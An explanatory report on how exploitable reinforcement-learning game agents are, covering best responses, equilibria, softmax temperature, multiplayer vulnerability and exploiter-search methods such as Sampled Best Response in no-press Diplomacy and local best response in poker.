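# Exploitability of reinforcement-learning agents in multiplayer games: strongest exploiters, few-shot exploiters and softmax temperature

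## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be exploitable?

Exploitability is a game-theoretic measure of how much an opponent can gain against a player by knowing exactly how that player plays. People who build game-playing programs use it alongside winrates and ratings. It describes a program's result against the opponent best suited to beating it, whereas a winrate depends on which opponents the program happened to meet.

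The programs in this report learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent plays many games and a training algorithm makes the choices that led to good results more likely. Training produces a policy, which gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation and is now usually a neural network. Agents very often train against current or earlier copies of themselves, which researchers call self-play. Self-play provides as many opponents as needed, but they are all versions of the same agent, so an outside opponent may find weaknesses that none of the copies exploited.

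*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason to care about exploitability. If a program for a popular game is very strong, people begin to copy its style. Once enough players do, others benefit from studying that style and playing specifically against it, so a program with an exploitable policy may do well at first and badly later.

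### Best responses and equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the measure works. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player can follow a pure strategy, always making the same choice, or a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities.

If a player plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper beats the rocks (+0.50), ties with the papers and loses to the scissors (−0.25), averaging +0.25 per game. Always playing rock would average 0 against the same player, and always playing scissors −0.25. Mixing the three moves only averages these results, so always playing paper is the best response, the policy that earns one player the most when all other players' policies stay fixed.

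The exploitability of a policy is what the best responder gains over the ordinary result. Write π for the policies everyone ordinarily uses, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i, and v for player i's average score. Then player i's possible gain is

max over π′ of v(π′, π₋ᵢ) − v(π)

where π′ ranges over every policy player i could use instead. In the example two copies of the rock-heavy player average 0 against each other, the best responder averages 0.25, and the difference is 0.25. Where the seats in a game differ, the usual practice is to work out the gain for each seat and take the mean, as Gray and colleagues do and as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still does. Some papers report the sum over the seats instead, under the name NashConv, so a figure from one paper can be twice the comparable figure from another simply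 because the game has two players.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Exploitability is therefore zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3.

The probabilities have to hold at every decision, not just on average over a long session. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who rotates through rock, paper and scissors in order. The player chooses each move a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but anyone who spots the cycle can win every round.

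In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, a policy with zero exploitability guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent. Suppose two policies form an equilibrium in which the first player scores v* on average. The second player cannot gain by switching policies, so the first player cannot lose by that switch and scores at least v* whatever the opponent does. This v* is called the value of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard result behind the guarantee, which is that the equilibrium policy also does best against its own worst-case opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, so a player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even on average against anybody.

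A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. A player willing to give up the guarantee of not losing on average can often win more against weak opponents. With three or more players, that guarantee no longer holds, because several opponents may change their strategies at once.

### Why a high winrate gives no such floor

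An agent can beat every opponent it is tested against and still lose badly to one that was left out. Timbers and colleagues showed this in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker small enough to analyse completely. They trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method and matched it against a program built to approximate an equilibrium. The trained agent lost by 0.72 per game on average. Exact best responders, one for each seat, would win 4.78 from it in total, or about 2.4 per seat, more than three times its average loss in the match. The same total for a player who picks actions at random is 4.74, so by this measure training had not improved the agent.

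Strong play does not prevent exploitation either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers trained opponents specifically against KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. These opponents won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. They still lost to amateur human players, because they had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play Go well.

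Exploitability should not replace winrates, because it does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both lose every game to their best responder, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better.

### Softmax temperature

Most policy networks do not produce probabilities directly. They give each available action a a score z(a), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax temperature t is the number that divides the scores first:

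p(a) = exp(z(a)/t) ÷ Σ exp(z(b)/t)

with the sum running over all available actions b. Low t concentrates play on the top action; high t flattens the choice towards a uniform one. Language models use the same formula to control how varied their output is, as *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) describes.

An equivalent recipe, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) sets out, is to raise each probability to the power 1/t and rescale so that the total is 1. If the rock-heavy player's 50/25/25 split is the policy at t = 1, then:

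| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| t = 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| t = 0.5 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| t = 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The softmax temperature t controls how often the agent departs from its top-ranked option, without changing the ranking. At t = 0.1, the agent almost never departs from it. Changing t requires no retraining, so one trained network yields a range of policies, each with its own exploitability. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used t = 0.1 by default when they tested their networks against other agents.

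### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, including 34 supply centres. Players can keep one army or fleet for each supply centre they control, and a player wins by controlling a majority, 18. In the full game, players negotiate before every turn, and they make and break promises. The no-press version forbids all communication, but players can still read meaning into each other's orders. *DipLLM* (2025) lists some common signals, such as a support order that implies an alliance.

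Each turn, every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all orders are revealed together. The orders and the rules fully determine the next position, without dice. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit's hold or move, or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across water. All units have equal strength and a province holds only one unit, so if two unsupported units try to enter the same province, neither gets in. Support breaks the deadlock by adding one to the strength of the unit that receives it. According to the rulebook from Renegade Game Studios (2023), a player can support anyone's unit without asking, and the owner cannot refuse. An attack on the supporting unit cancels its support even if the attack fails, unless the attack comes from the province the support is directed into. In that case, the attack cancels the support only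 if it drives the supporting unit out.

Anthony and colleagues give an example with three countries. France wants to move an army from Paris into Burgundy. Germany can block the move by also ordering its unit in Munich to Burgundy. France can then get in by having its unit in Marseilles support the move, which makes it two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, France loses that support, the strengths are equal again and the French army stays in Paris.

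Suppose France is a program that always gives this pair of orders in this position. An Italian player who knows this can cancel the support every time with a single order, even if the attack fails to take Marseilles. An Italian player who doesn't know it has to guess, because the unit in Marseilles might be holding or moving somewhere else, and the attack might achieve nothing. France can protect itself by varying its orders, as the rock-paper-scissors player does. Anthony and colleagues conclude that a player in this game has to use a mixed strategy.

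Prediction also helps in Diplomacy because a support order counts only if it matches the move that the other player actually ordered. In the full game, players arrange this by talking. In the no-press game, someone who can predict a neighbour's move can support it when convenient without any agreement, and can move into a supply centre on the turn its defender leaves. An exploiter can therefore take advantage of moves its opponents were already going to make, instead of having to fight all six at once.

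### The 1v6 game and the margin

Researchers usually test a Diplomacy policy in 1v6 games, in which one agent plays against six copies of another. To measure exploitability, they use the policy under test for the six copies and an exploiter, an agent built to approximate a best response to that policy, as the single player. Some countries are easier to play than others, so the single player's country has to vary from game to game.

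Anthony and colleagues give a winner 1 point; if the game runs out of time, the n surviving players get 1/n each. Gray and colleagues mostly split the point for a drawn game in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. In both systems the seven scores add up to 1, so seven equal players average 1/7, or 14.3%. The exploiter's margin is its average score minus that baseline. Anthony and colleagues reported that their strongest exploiters scored 48%, a margin of about 34 percentage points.

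An exploiter can beat one opponent by a large margin and still play poorly against others. Gray and colleagues built two programs that look one turn ahead. BRBot searches for the best reply to a network trained to imitate human players, and SearchBot searches for an approximate equilibrium. Against six copies of the imitation network, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. But BRBot scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots. Part of BRBot's score against the imitation network came from fitting that opponent closely, and that advantage did not carry over to other opponents.

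### Every exploiter gives only a lower bound

Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible policy against the agent, which is feasible only in small games. *NashPG* (2025) computes this policy exactly for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but for larger games it trains an exploiter against the agent's fixed policy instead. Timbers and colleagues describe exact calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Anthony and colleagues estimate the size of Diplomacy's game tree at around 10⁹⁰⁰, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. Researchers cannot compute an exact best response by working through a tree that large, so they have to search for good exploiters by sampling or by training them.

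The true best response does at least as well as any exploiter, so the 34-point margin is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, which may be much higher. Low margins are much harder to interpret, because they can result from either a sound policy or a weak exploiter. For example, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several ways of defending KataGo, and one defended version won every game against the original attacker, which had not yet adapted to the defence. Further training against that version raised the attacker's winrate from 0% back to 92%.

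A policy's exploitability cannot be negative, because a best responder can always play the same policy as the other six players and collect an equal share of 14.3%. If an exploiter scores less than that, say 10%, its score does not show how far above zero the policy's exploitability is.

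## What does exploitability measure when more than two players are involved?

With three or more players, exploitability still measures how much one player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs, but it no longer measures how much an agent can lose. The two amounts are equal in a two-player zero-sum game because every point the best responder gains comes from the agent. With a third player, the responder can also gain points from that player, and the agent can lose points to them.

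MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure the possible loss separately, under the name vulnerability. They keep player i's policy πᵢ fixed and let everybody else switch to whatever hurts player i most. The vulnerability is the resulting drop in player i's score:

v(π) − min over π′₋ᵢ of v(πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ)

Their example is a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack another player. An attack on player 0 takes β points from player 0, unless player 0 is defending. Players 1 and 2 can also take β points from each other, but only if the victim is attacking player 0. In one Nash equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone scores 0. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 gains β from player 0 but loses β to player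 2, so player 1 still scores 0. But player 0 loses β, even though it was playing an equilibrium policy and nobody formed an alliance. If players 1 and 2 both switch, player 0 loses 2β.

### A majority game

An even simpler game shows how much exploitability and vulnerability can differ. Three players each choose A or B without seeing the others' choices, and the majority splits a prize of 1. If only two agree, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. If all three agree, each gets 1/3.

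Three players who always choose A are in a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switches to B is alone and gets 0 instead of 1/3. "Always A" therefore has zero exploitability, and so does "always B". Yet a player who always chooses A gets 0 every time against two players who always choose B.

No policy in this game guarantees the equilibrium score of 1/3. A player who chooses A with probability p averages p/3 if the other two players always choose A, and (1 − p)/3 if they always choose B. The highest average a player can guarantee is 1/6, by choosing A half the time.

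Now suppose that everyone chooses A with probability 60%. A single player who switches to "always A" finds two other As 36% of the time, for a score of 1/3, and exactly one other A 48% of the time, for a score of 1/2. That averages 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, which is more than 1/3, so the 60/40 mix is exploitable. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Everyone's chance of choosing A | Score of one "always A" player | Gain over 1/3 |
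|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.360 | 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 0.360 | 0.027 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0 |

The even mix is safe from a single deviator only if the players mix exactly evenly. Not mixing at all is just as safe and much easier. Lowering the softmax temperature of the 60/40 policy from 1 to 0.1 makes it roughly 98/2 and cuts the possible gain from 0.027 to about 0.005. In rock-paper-scissors, the same change makes the rock-heavy player far more exploitable. The effect of temperature therefore depends on the game, so anyone using temperature to infer how well an agent mixes has to take the game into account.

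### Equilibria that do not fit together

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are interchangeable. If the players each compute a different equilibrium and play their own strategy from it, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. This can fail in other games. MacQueen and Wright give the example of a game in which two players score 1 each if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b, but if one player has learned a and the other has learned b, they both score 0.

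Something similar seems to happen in Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned the game by self-play without human data. One copy of DORA averaged 7.5% against six copies from a second training run that differed only in its random seed, and one copy from the second run averaged 3.2% against six from the first. The lone agent did far worse than the equal share of 14.3% in both cases, whereas in a two-player match one side's bad result would be the other side's good one.

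According to the paper, this happens because allies have to agree on details such as which unit attacks and which supports. Support has to match the other player's move, so an agent that has settled on one arrangement fails among agents that use another. DORA also scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' search program, while SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA as playing poorly with agents other than itself.

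These scores are consistent with the two runs having reached different equilibria, but they do not establish that either run reached one. There is also some evidence that the problem is avoidable. Gray and colleagues ran SearchBot's search several times on the same position and averaged the policies. The average was about as close to an equilibrium of that one-turn problem as the separate policies were. All the searches relied on the same imitation of human play, which may be why their results agreed.

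### Sum, average, largest gain and 1v6 score

Papers also differ in how they combine players' gains into one figure. NashConv is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. Gray and colleagues use the average of these gains, as do Fan and Farina (2026) in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which presents a software framework for research on games, uses the name exploitability for this average only in two-player games with a constant total score.

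Other authors take the largest gᵢ. Ganzfried calls this figure exploitability in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), and Li and Huang call it the best-response gap in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026).

Away from equilibrium, the sum, the average and the largest gain can give quite different impressions, as two imaginary Diplomacy agents show:

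| What a best responder gains | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in each of the seven countries | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 in one country, nothing in the other six | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Fan and Farina note the general rule that the second row illustrates. With n players, an average gain of ε allows a largest gain of up to nε. The largest gain is therefore the better measure for someone who wants a guarantee for every seat, while the average is more natural for an exploiter who cannot choose which country to play.

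The 1v6 margin estimates the average gain. Identical policies average exactly 1/7 across the seven countries, so if the exploiter plays each country equally often, subtracting 1/7 from its average score gives the same result as subtracting each country's ordinary score and then averaging. With a perfect best responder, the margin would equal the average gain. Anthony and colleagues' strongest exploiters had a margin of about 0.34, which corresponds to a NashConv of at least 2.4. Readers comparing papers need to know which of these measures each paper reports.

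None of the figures measures how close the players' scores are to those of an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a game with only one Nash equilibrium. Another pair of policies in that game gives very different rewards from the equilibrium, even though neither player could gain more than 1 point by switching to another policy.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

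Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but finding one becomes much harder beyond two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried describes the problem as PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but researchers know no fast general way to find it. Finding an equilibrium is hard even in three-player Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and there is one round of betting. The best exact solver took 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck and failed to finish within eight hours with a five-card deck.

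This hardness applies to finding an unexploitable policy, not to testing a given one. Gray and colleagues point out that once six of the seven players in Diplomacy have fixed policies, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-player problem. That problem is still enormous.

Many learning methods reach a weaker kind of solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a probability distribution μ over combinations of everyone's actions, so it allows players to coordinate their random choices. Each player must decide in advance whether to follow the distribution or to commit to a single action a′ᵢ. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if committing never pays, for any player i or any action:

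E[rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[rᵢ(a)], with a drawn from μ

Here rᵢ is player i's score. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

Learning algorithms can reach this target because they minimise regret, which is how much more a player would have scored over all past rounds by always choosing the single best action. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Gray and colleagues rely on this property for SearchBot's search method. Anthony and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of players in continuous-time fictitious play, where each player keeps responding to the history of everyone's choices.

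However, the coordination may disappear when the agents meet new opponents. In the majority game, suppose a shared signal tells all three players to choose A 60% of the time and B the other 40%. Everyone who follows it gets 1/3, while someone who commits to A gets 1/3 only 60% of the time, or 0.2 on average. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Without the signal, if each player independently chooses A with probability 60%, the result is the exploitable mix from the table above.

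MacQueen and Wright explain that the players' shared history can act as the signal during training. A standard policy network gives separate probabilities for each player, so a network that imitates the average of past play loses the links between players' choices. To preserve these links, FPPI-2, one of the training methods designed by Anthony and colleagues, stores past networks and samples one for all the opponents to share.

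MacQueen and Wright show that self-play can still produce policies with limited vulnerability in multiplayer games that meet two conditions. First, the game must break down, at least approximately, into separate two-player constant-sum games. Second, any equilibrium of the whole game must be close to an equilibrium in each of those two-player games. Offense-Defense meets the first condition but not the second. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play ends up in a part of the game where both conditions roughly hold, which may help explain its success in multiplayer poker. The result seems unlikely to apply to Diplomacy, because the outcome of a single move can depend on orders from three countries at once.

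### Can a newcomer invade a population of copies?

Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could be hard to exploit for an opponent that has seen only a little of their play (low few-shot exploitability) without being strong at the game. The agents could all play moves fixed in advance and unite to defeat anyone who departed from them. Even an exploiter with full knowledge of the policy would do no better, because if six copies reliably defeat every deviator, its best response is to play the same moves and take a one-seventh share (14.3%). "Always A" players get the same protection without any such plan, since the rules of the majority game already penalize whoever disagrees.

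Games against outside opponents can show whether agents rely on a private convention. The final networks of Anthony and colleagues averaged between 19% and 26% against six copies of DipNet, an earlier network that imitates human players, so they had evidently learned more than such a convention.

Exploitability is also still useful despite the objection, because people sometimes want to know about a population of identical agents. Anthony and colleagues connect 1v6 scores with evolutionary game theory, where the question is whether a newcomer with a different policy can invade such a population. A best responder is the most successful lone invader possible. Gray and colleagues worry about this kind of invasion when many people copy a strong program. In the example, an "always A" player can invade a population of 60/40 mixers, and a population of "always A" players is safe from invasion.

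A strategy with zero exploitability can still be invaded. Among players who mix evenly, a lone "always A" player only ties, scoring 1/3. But when two "always A" players meet one even mixer, they average 0.417 each, so a small group of them would do better than the mixers and could spread. A 1v6 game cannot test for this because it has only one newcomer. It also doesn't cover two exploiters who cooperate, or games where all seven players are different.

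### Multiplayer methods in 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the single-deviator measure and looks for better ways to reduce it. Ganzfried's algorithm computes every player's best response, adjusts all the policies to shrink the gains from deviating, and repeats. Ganzfried judges the result by the largest gain, but the algorithm reduces the sum of the gains because the sum changes more smoothly as the policies change. In five-card, three-player Kuhn poker, this brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when targeting the largest gain directly. With six cards, older methods did better than the new algorithm on its own. A hybrid that began with 1,000 rounds of fictitious play brought the largest gain below 0.0001. These are good approximations, but the method isn't guaranteed to converge, and even the six-card game has only 24 distinguishable decision situations per player.

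Li and Huang study programs that compute a policy for the whole game in advance and then recompute part of it during play. In two-player zero-sum games, established methods ensure that recomputing does not increase exploitability. These methods solve an auxiliary game, and even in the two-player case, exploitability can depend on which of its equilibria they choose. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) more than halved exploitability in some cases by choosing more carefully.

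With three players, the usual guarantee no longer holds. In one of Li and Huang's examples, a player changes action and neither gains nor loses, but the change moves one point from a second player to a third. The second player can now gain a point by switching actions, so the largest gain available to any player from switching rises from 0 to 1.

Li and Huang therefore check each update after computing it. They prove that

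new largest gain ≤ old largest gain + A + ε + M + Θ

The term A is what the updating player could already have gained in that part of the game, and ε is how much of that gain the update misses. M is the total the opponents could gain there beyond what the old policy gave them. Θ bounds the change in the players' total score and is zero in constant-sum games.

A standard updating method raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and in 2% of cases in Leduc poker. Li and Huang then rejected every update for which a sharper version of their bound exceeded 0.02. This excluded all the harmful updates and kept 41% of updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc.

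The check requires exact best responses to the end of the recomputed part of the game. It does not yet cover programs such as SearchBot, which look only a short way ahead and estimate the rest with a network. It also limits only what one player can gain by switching alone, so a policy that passes can still score nothing when two other players change together, as "always A" does.

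## How do researchers search for the strongest exploiter?

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, so researchers do not have to search for it. The calculation works backwards from the final positions. Where the opponents move, it averages the results using the probabilities in their policies. Where the exploiter moves, it keeps the action with the highest average. If the game has hidden information, the exploiter must choose the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart, so the calculation weights those situations by how likely each is. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that a single backward pass is enough when the opponent's policy is fixed everywhere. Methods for finding an equilibrium typically need many passes because both players' policies keep changing.

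When the agent is a neural network, researchers first have to put its action probabilities in a table. In the tests for *NashDreamer* (2026), a method for training agents in games with hidden information, they query the network at every decision point in the game and then compute the best response to the resulting table.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made it practical to calculate exploitability exactly for five two-player games with millions of decision points each. In one, Abrupt Dark Hex, players claim cells on a nine-cell board without seeing each other's pieces. The game has 29 billion states and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. Their program calculates a policy's exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

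Diplomacy is far too large to search exhaustively. Anthony and colleagues estimate that a single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of all players' orders. Even at the lower figure, a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 30,000 years to cover one turn.

### Sampled Best Response

Anthony and colleagues' answer is Sampled Best Response (SBR), which looks one turn ahead and considers only a small sample of what could happen. It needs three things: a base policy, which is the policy to exploit; a candidate policy, which suggests moves for the exploiter; and a value function v, a network that estimates a player's final score from a position. On each turn, the exploiter follows four steps:

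1. Draw B base profiles from the base policy. Each is one complete set of orders for the other six players.
2. Draw C candidate actions from the candidate policy. Each is a complete set of orders for the exploiter's own units.
3. Combine every candidate with every base profile, work out the position that follows under the rules, and average v over the B positions for each candidate.
4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

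The quantity that step 3 tries to estimate is the one-turn value of an action a in position s:

Q(a) = E[V(T(s, a, a₋ᵢ))], with a₋ᵢ drawn from the base policy

Here T gives the next position once everyone has moved, and V is the exploiter's expected final score if all seven players follow the base policy from then on. SBR replaces the expectation with an average over the sampled profiles b₁ to b_B, and the true V with the network v:

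Q̂(c) = (1/B) × [v(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + v(T(s, c, b_B))]

Take the earlier example in which France wants to enter Burgundy, and let the exploiter play Italy, with an army in Piedmont. Set B = 2 and C = 3. In the first base profile, the French unit in Marseilles supports the move to Burgundy. In the second, it leaves for Spain. The values below are invented:

| Candidate order for Piedmont | Marseilles supports | Marseilles leaves | Average |
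|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Marseilles | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Move to Tyrolia | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Hold | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

SBR moves the army to Marseilles. With only the first profile, it would have chosen Tyrolia.

The search tests all three candidates against the same two profiles, which removes much of the sampling noise from the comparison. If each candidate had its own sample of opponents' orders, Marseilles might look better than Tyrolia just because France happened to leave more often in the sample for Marseilles.

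### What the approximations cost

SBR makes three approximations, and each can cause it to miss a good exploit. It improves only the current turn, so it favors a sacrifice that pays off three turns later only if the value network already rates the resulting position highly. It considers only the candidates it has drawn, so it can't find a strong set of orders that the candidate policy did not generate. And it evaluates those candidates against a few sampled profiles instead of the opponents' full range of play.

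The example shows how the last of these goes wrong. Suppose the French unit supports Burgundy 90% of the time and leaves 10% of the time. The move to Marseilles is then worth 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.17, less than the 0.196 for the move to Tyrolia. But SBR picks Marseilles whenever at least one of its two profiles shows the unit leaving, which happens 19% of the time. With four profiles, it makes this mistake only when at least two show the unit leaving, which happens about 5% of the time.

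SBR also overestimated the value of its chosen move, at 0.21 instead of 0.17. Researchers measure exploitability from the exploiter's score in complete games, not from its own estimates. A bad estimate therefore makes the exploiter play worse, which lowers the bound on exploitability but leaves it valid.

Anthony and colleagues tested SBR in Colonel Blotto, a one-turn game in which players divide coins between several fields and the highest bidder wins each field. Blotto is small enough to compute exact best responses, so they ran fictitious play once with exact responses to past play and once with SBR. In a two-player version with 3,003 possible actions, SBR got as close to equilibrium in one second as exact responses did in over three hours. But SBR eventually stopped improving, and exact responses overtook it where there was enough time.

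The Blotto tests also suggest that drawing more candidates does not always help. With few base profiles, the fictitious-play version did best with only two to four candidates, probably because the highest of many crude estimates tends to be an overestimate. With more profiles, extra candidates helped a lot. In a second set of experiments, designed to resemble the Diplomacy training more closely, extra candidates generally helped even with few profiles. The best ratio of candidates to profiles therefore depends on the setting, and the Blotto results can't determine it for Diplomacy.

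### The strongest exploiter in the Diplomacy study

SBR is a recipe with several free choices, and Anthony and colleagues tried different ones. The strongest exploiter they found for their trained agents used:

- base profiles from the tested policy,
- candidates from both the tested policy and the imitation network, the network trained on human games from which training began,
- the tested policy's own value function,
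- 64 candidates at each of the softmax temperatures 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

That gives 256 candidates per turn, compared with 16 during training. The number of base profiles stayed small, at one, two or four.

The tested policy is a natural source of candidate moves because it already plays well against copies of itself. However, training may have made some good replies very rare in its play, so a search that used only this policy could miss them. The imitation network adds moves that human players often choose.

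Using a range of temperatures also adds variety. A sample of 64 moves from the rock-heavy player at t = 0.1 has only about a 12% chance of containing anything except rock, and repeated candidates don't help SBR, which needs each action only once. Higher temperatures add unusual orders, most of them probably bad, which the value function then filters. Low temperatures make sure the sample includes the orders the network makes most probable.

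The value function matters because the one-turn value depends on how the game continues when the tested policy controls the other countries. The tested policy's own value network learned from game results from the same training run, so its estimates should fit these opponents better than an outside network's.

The imitation network also had a value function, learned from the results of human games. Anthony and colleagues found that this value function was inaccurate for games between copies of the imitation network and produced weak exploits, because networks that imitate people do not play out a position exactly as people would. For example, the imitation network sometimes ordered all its units to hold for many turns in a row, apparently because it had learned from people who abandoned their games. The researchers therefore took a value function and some of the candidates from one of their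 reinforcement-learning runs.

The borrowed network was better than the original but still an imperfect fit, because it had learned from games between much stronger agents. Anthony and colleagues suggest this as one reason they could not clearly rank the imitation network and the trained agents by exploitability using their best exploiters. The exploiter for the imitation network may have missed more weaknesses than the exploiters for the trained agents did.

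A similar problem affects comparisons within one training run. If researchers apply the recipe to an early network and a late one, the exploiter changes with the agent, because it takes its candidates and value function from the network it attacks. A late network may be harder to exploit but still lose by the same margin, because the exploiter's candidates and value function are also better. Few-shot exploiters avoid this by using networks independent of the tested agent.

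### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a closely related method, local best response (LBR), for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Like SBR, LBR looks only one action ahead. Unlike SBR, it doesn't need to sample, because the main uncertainty in this game is which two cards the opponent holds, and LBR can track all 1,326 possible pairs.

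At the start of a hand, every pair of cards that includes none of LBR's own is equally likely. When the opponent acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the tested policy would take that action with those cards, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities because LBR has full access to the policy.

LBR then chooses its action on a simple assumption: unless the opponent folds at once, nobody will bet again for the rest of the hand. If there is no bet to match, betting a chips into a pot of P chips is worth

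U(a) = f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that stay in. Suppose the pot is 10, LBR considers betting 10, the opponent folds half the time, and LBR wins 30% of the time when the opponent stays in. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips. If LBR's overall chance of winning is 40%, checking is worth only 4, so it bluffs.

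Lisý and Bowling used LBR against programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2016, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h) separated the top three programs in their matches. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. LBR won more than 3,180 mbb/h from every competition program they tested, whereas the programs would have lost only 750 mbb/h by folding every hand. LBR's best result against Slumbot was higher than its best result against Act1, even though Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition.

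LBR's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up, and restricting its choices can make it stronger. Against a player who always calls, the best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the cards and then betting everything on hands that are more likely to win than lose. LBR won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two of the four betting rounds to bet, it won 49.

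LBR can also miss an exploit. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a program that tracked its cards exactly but had learned to handle only a few bet sizes. When LBR was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 mbb/h, although a true best response with the same sizes would have won 90. When LBR could choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h because the program responded poorly to sizes it had not learned to handle.

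### Freezing the opponents and training one learner

SBR and LBR both rely on an external estimate of what happens after the next move. Researchers can avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train the exploiter against opponents with fixed policies.

This leaves the single-player problem that Gray and colleagues described. From the learner's point of view, the chance that action a leads from position s to position s′ is

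P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

where the sum covers all the opponents' actions a₋ᵢ that, together with a, produce s′. As long as the opponents' policies stay fixed, so do these probabilities, and the six other players in Diplomacy are no different from a complicated set of dice. Standard reinforcement learning methods apply, and the optimal policy in this single-player problem is exactly a best response. In self-play, by contrast, the opponents change while the agent is learning.

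The learner receives feedback from whole games, so in principle it can discover plans that unfold over many turns. It must play many games against the tested agent, but it does not need access to the agent's networks. However, learning can be slow or fail altogether. An untrained learner that loses every game to six strong opponents receives the same score whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

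ISMCTS-BR, a method from Timbers and colleagues, uses search to exploit frozen opponents. Before each move, the exploiter works out how likely each possible set of hidden cards is, as LBR does. It then samples from these sets and tries out many lines of play, using the tested policy for the opponent's moves and spending more time on its own moves that look promising. Where a line stops, a neural network estimates the result, whereas LBR assumes that nobody will bet again. The network is trained to predict how games end and which moves the search will choose.

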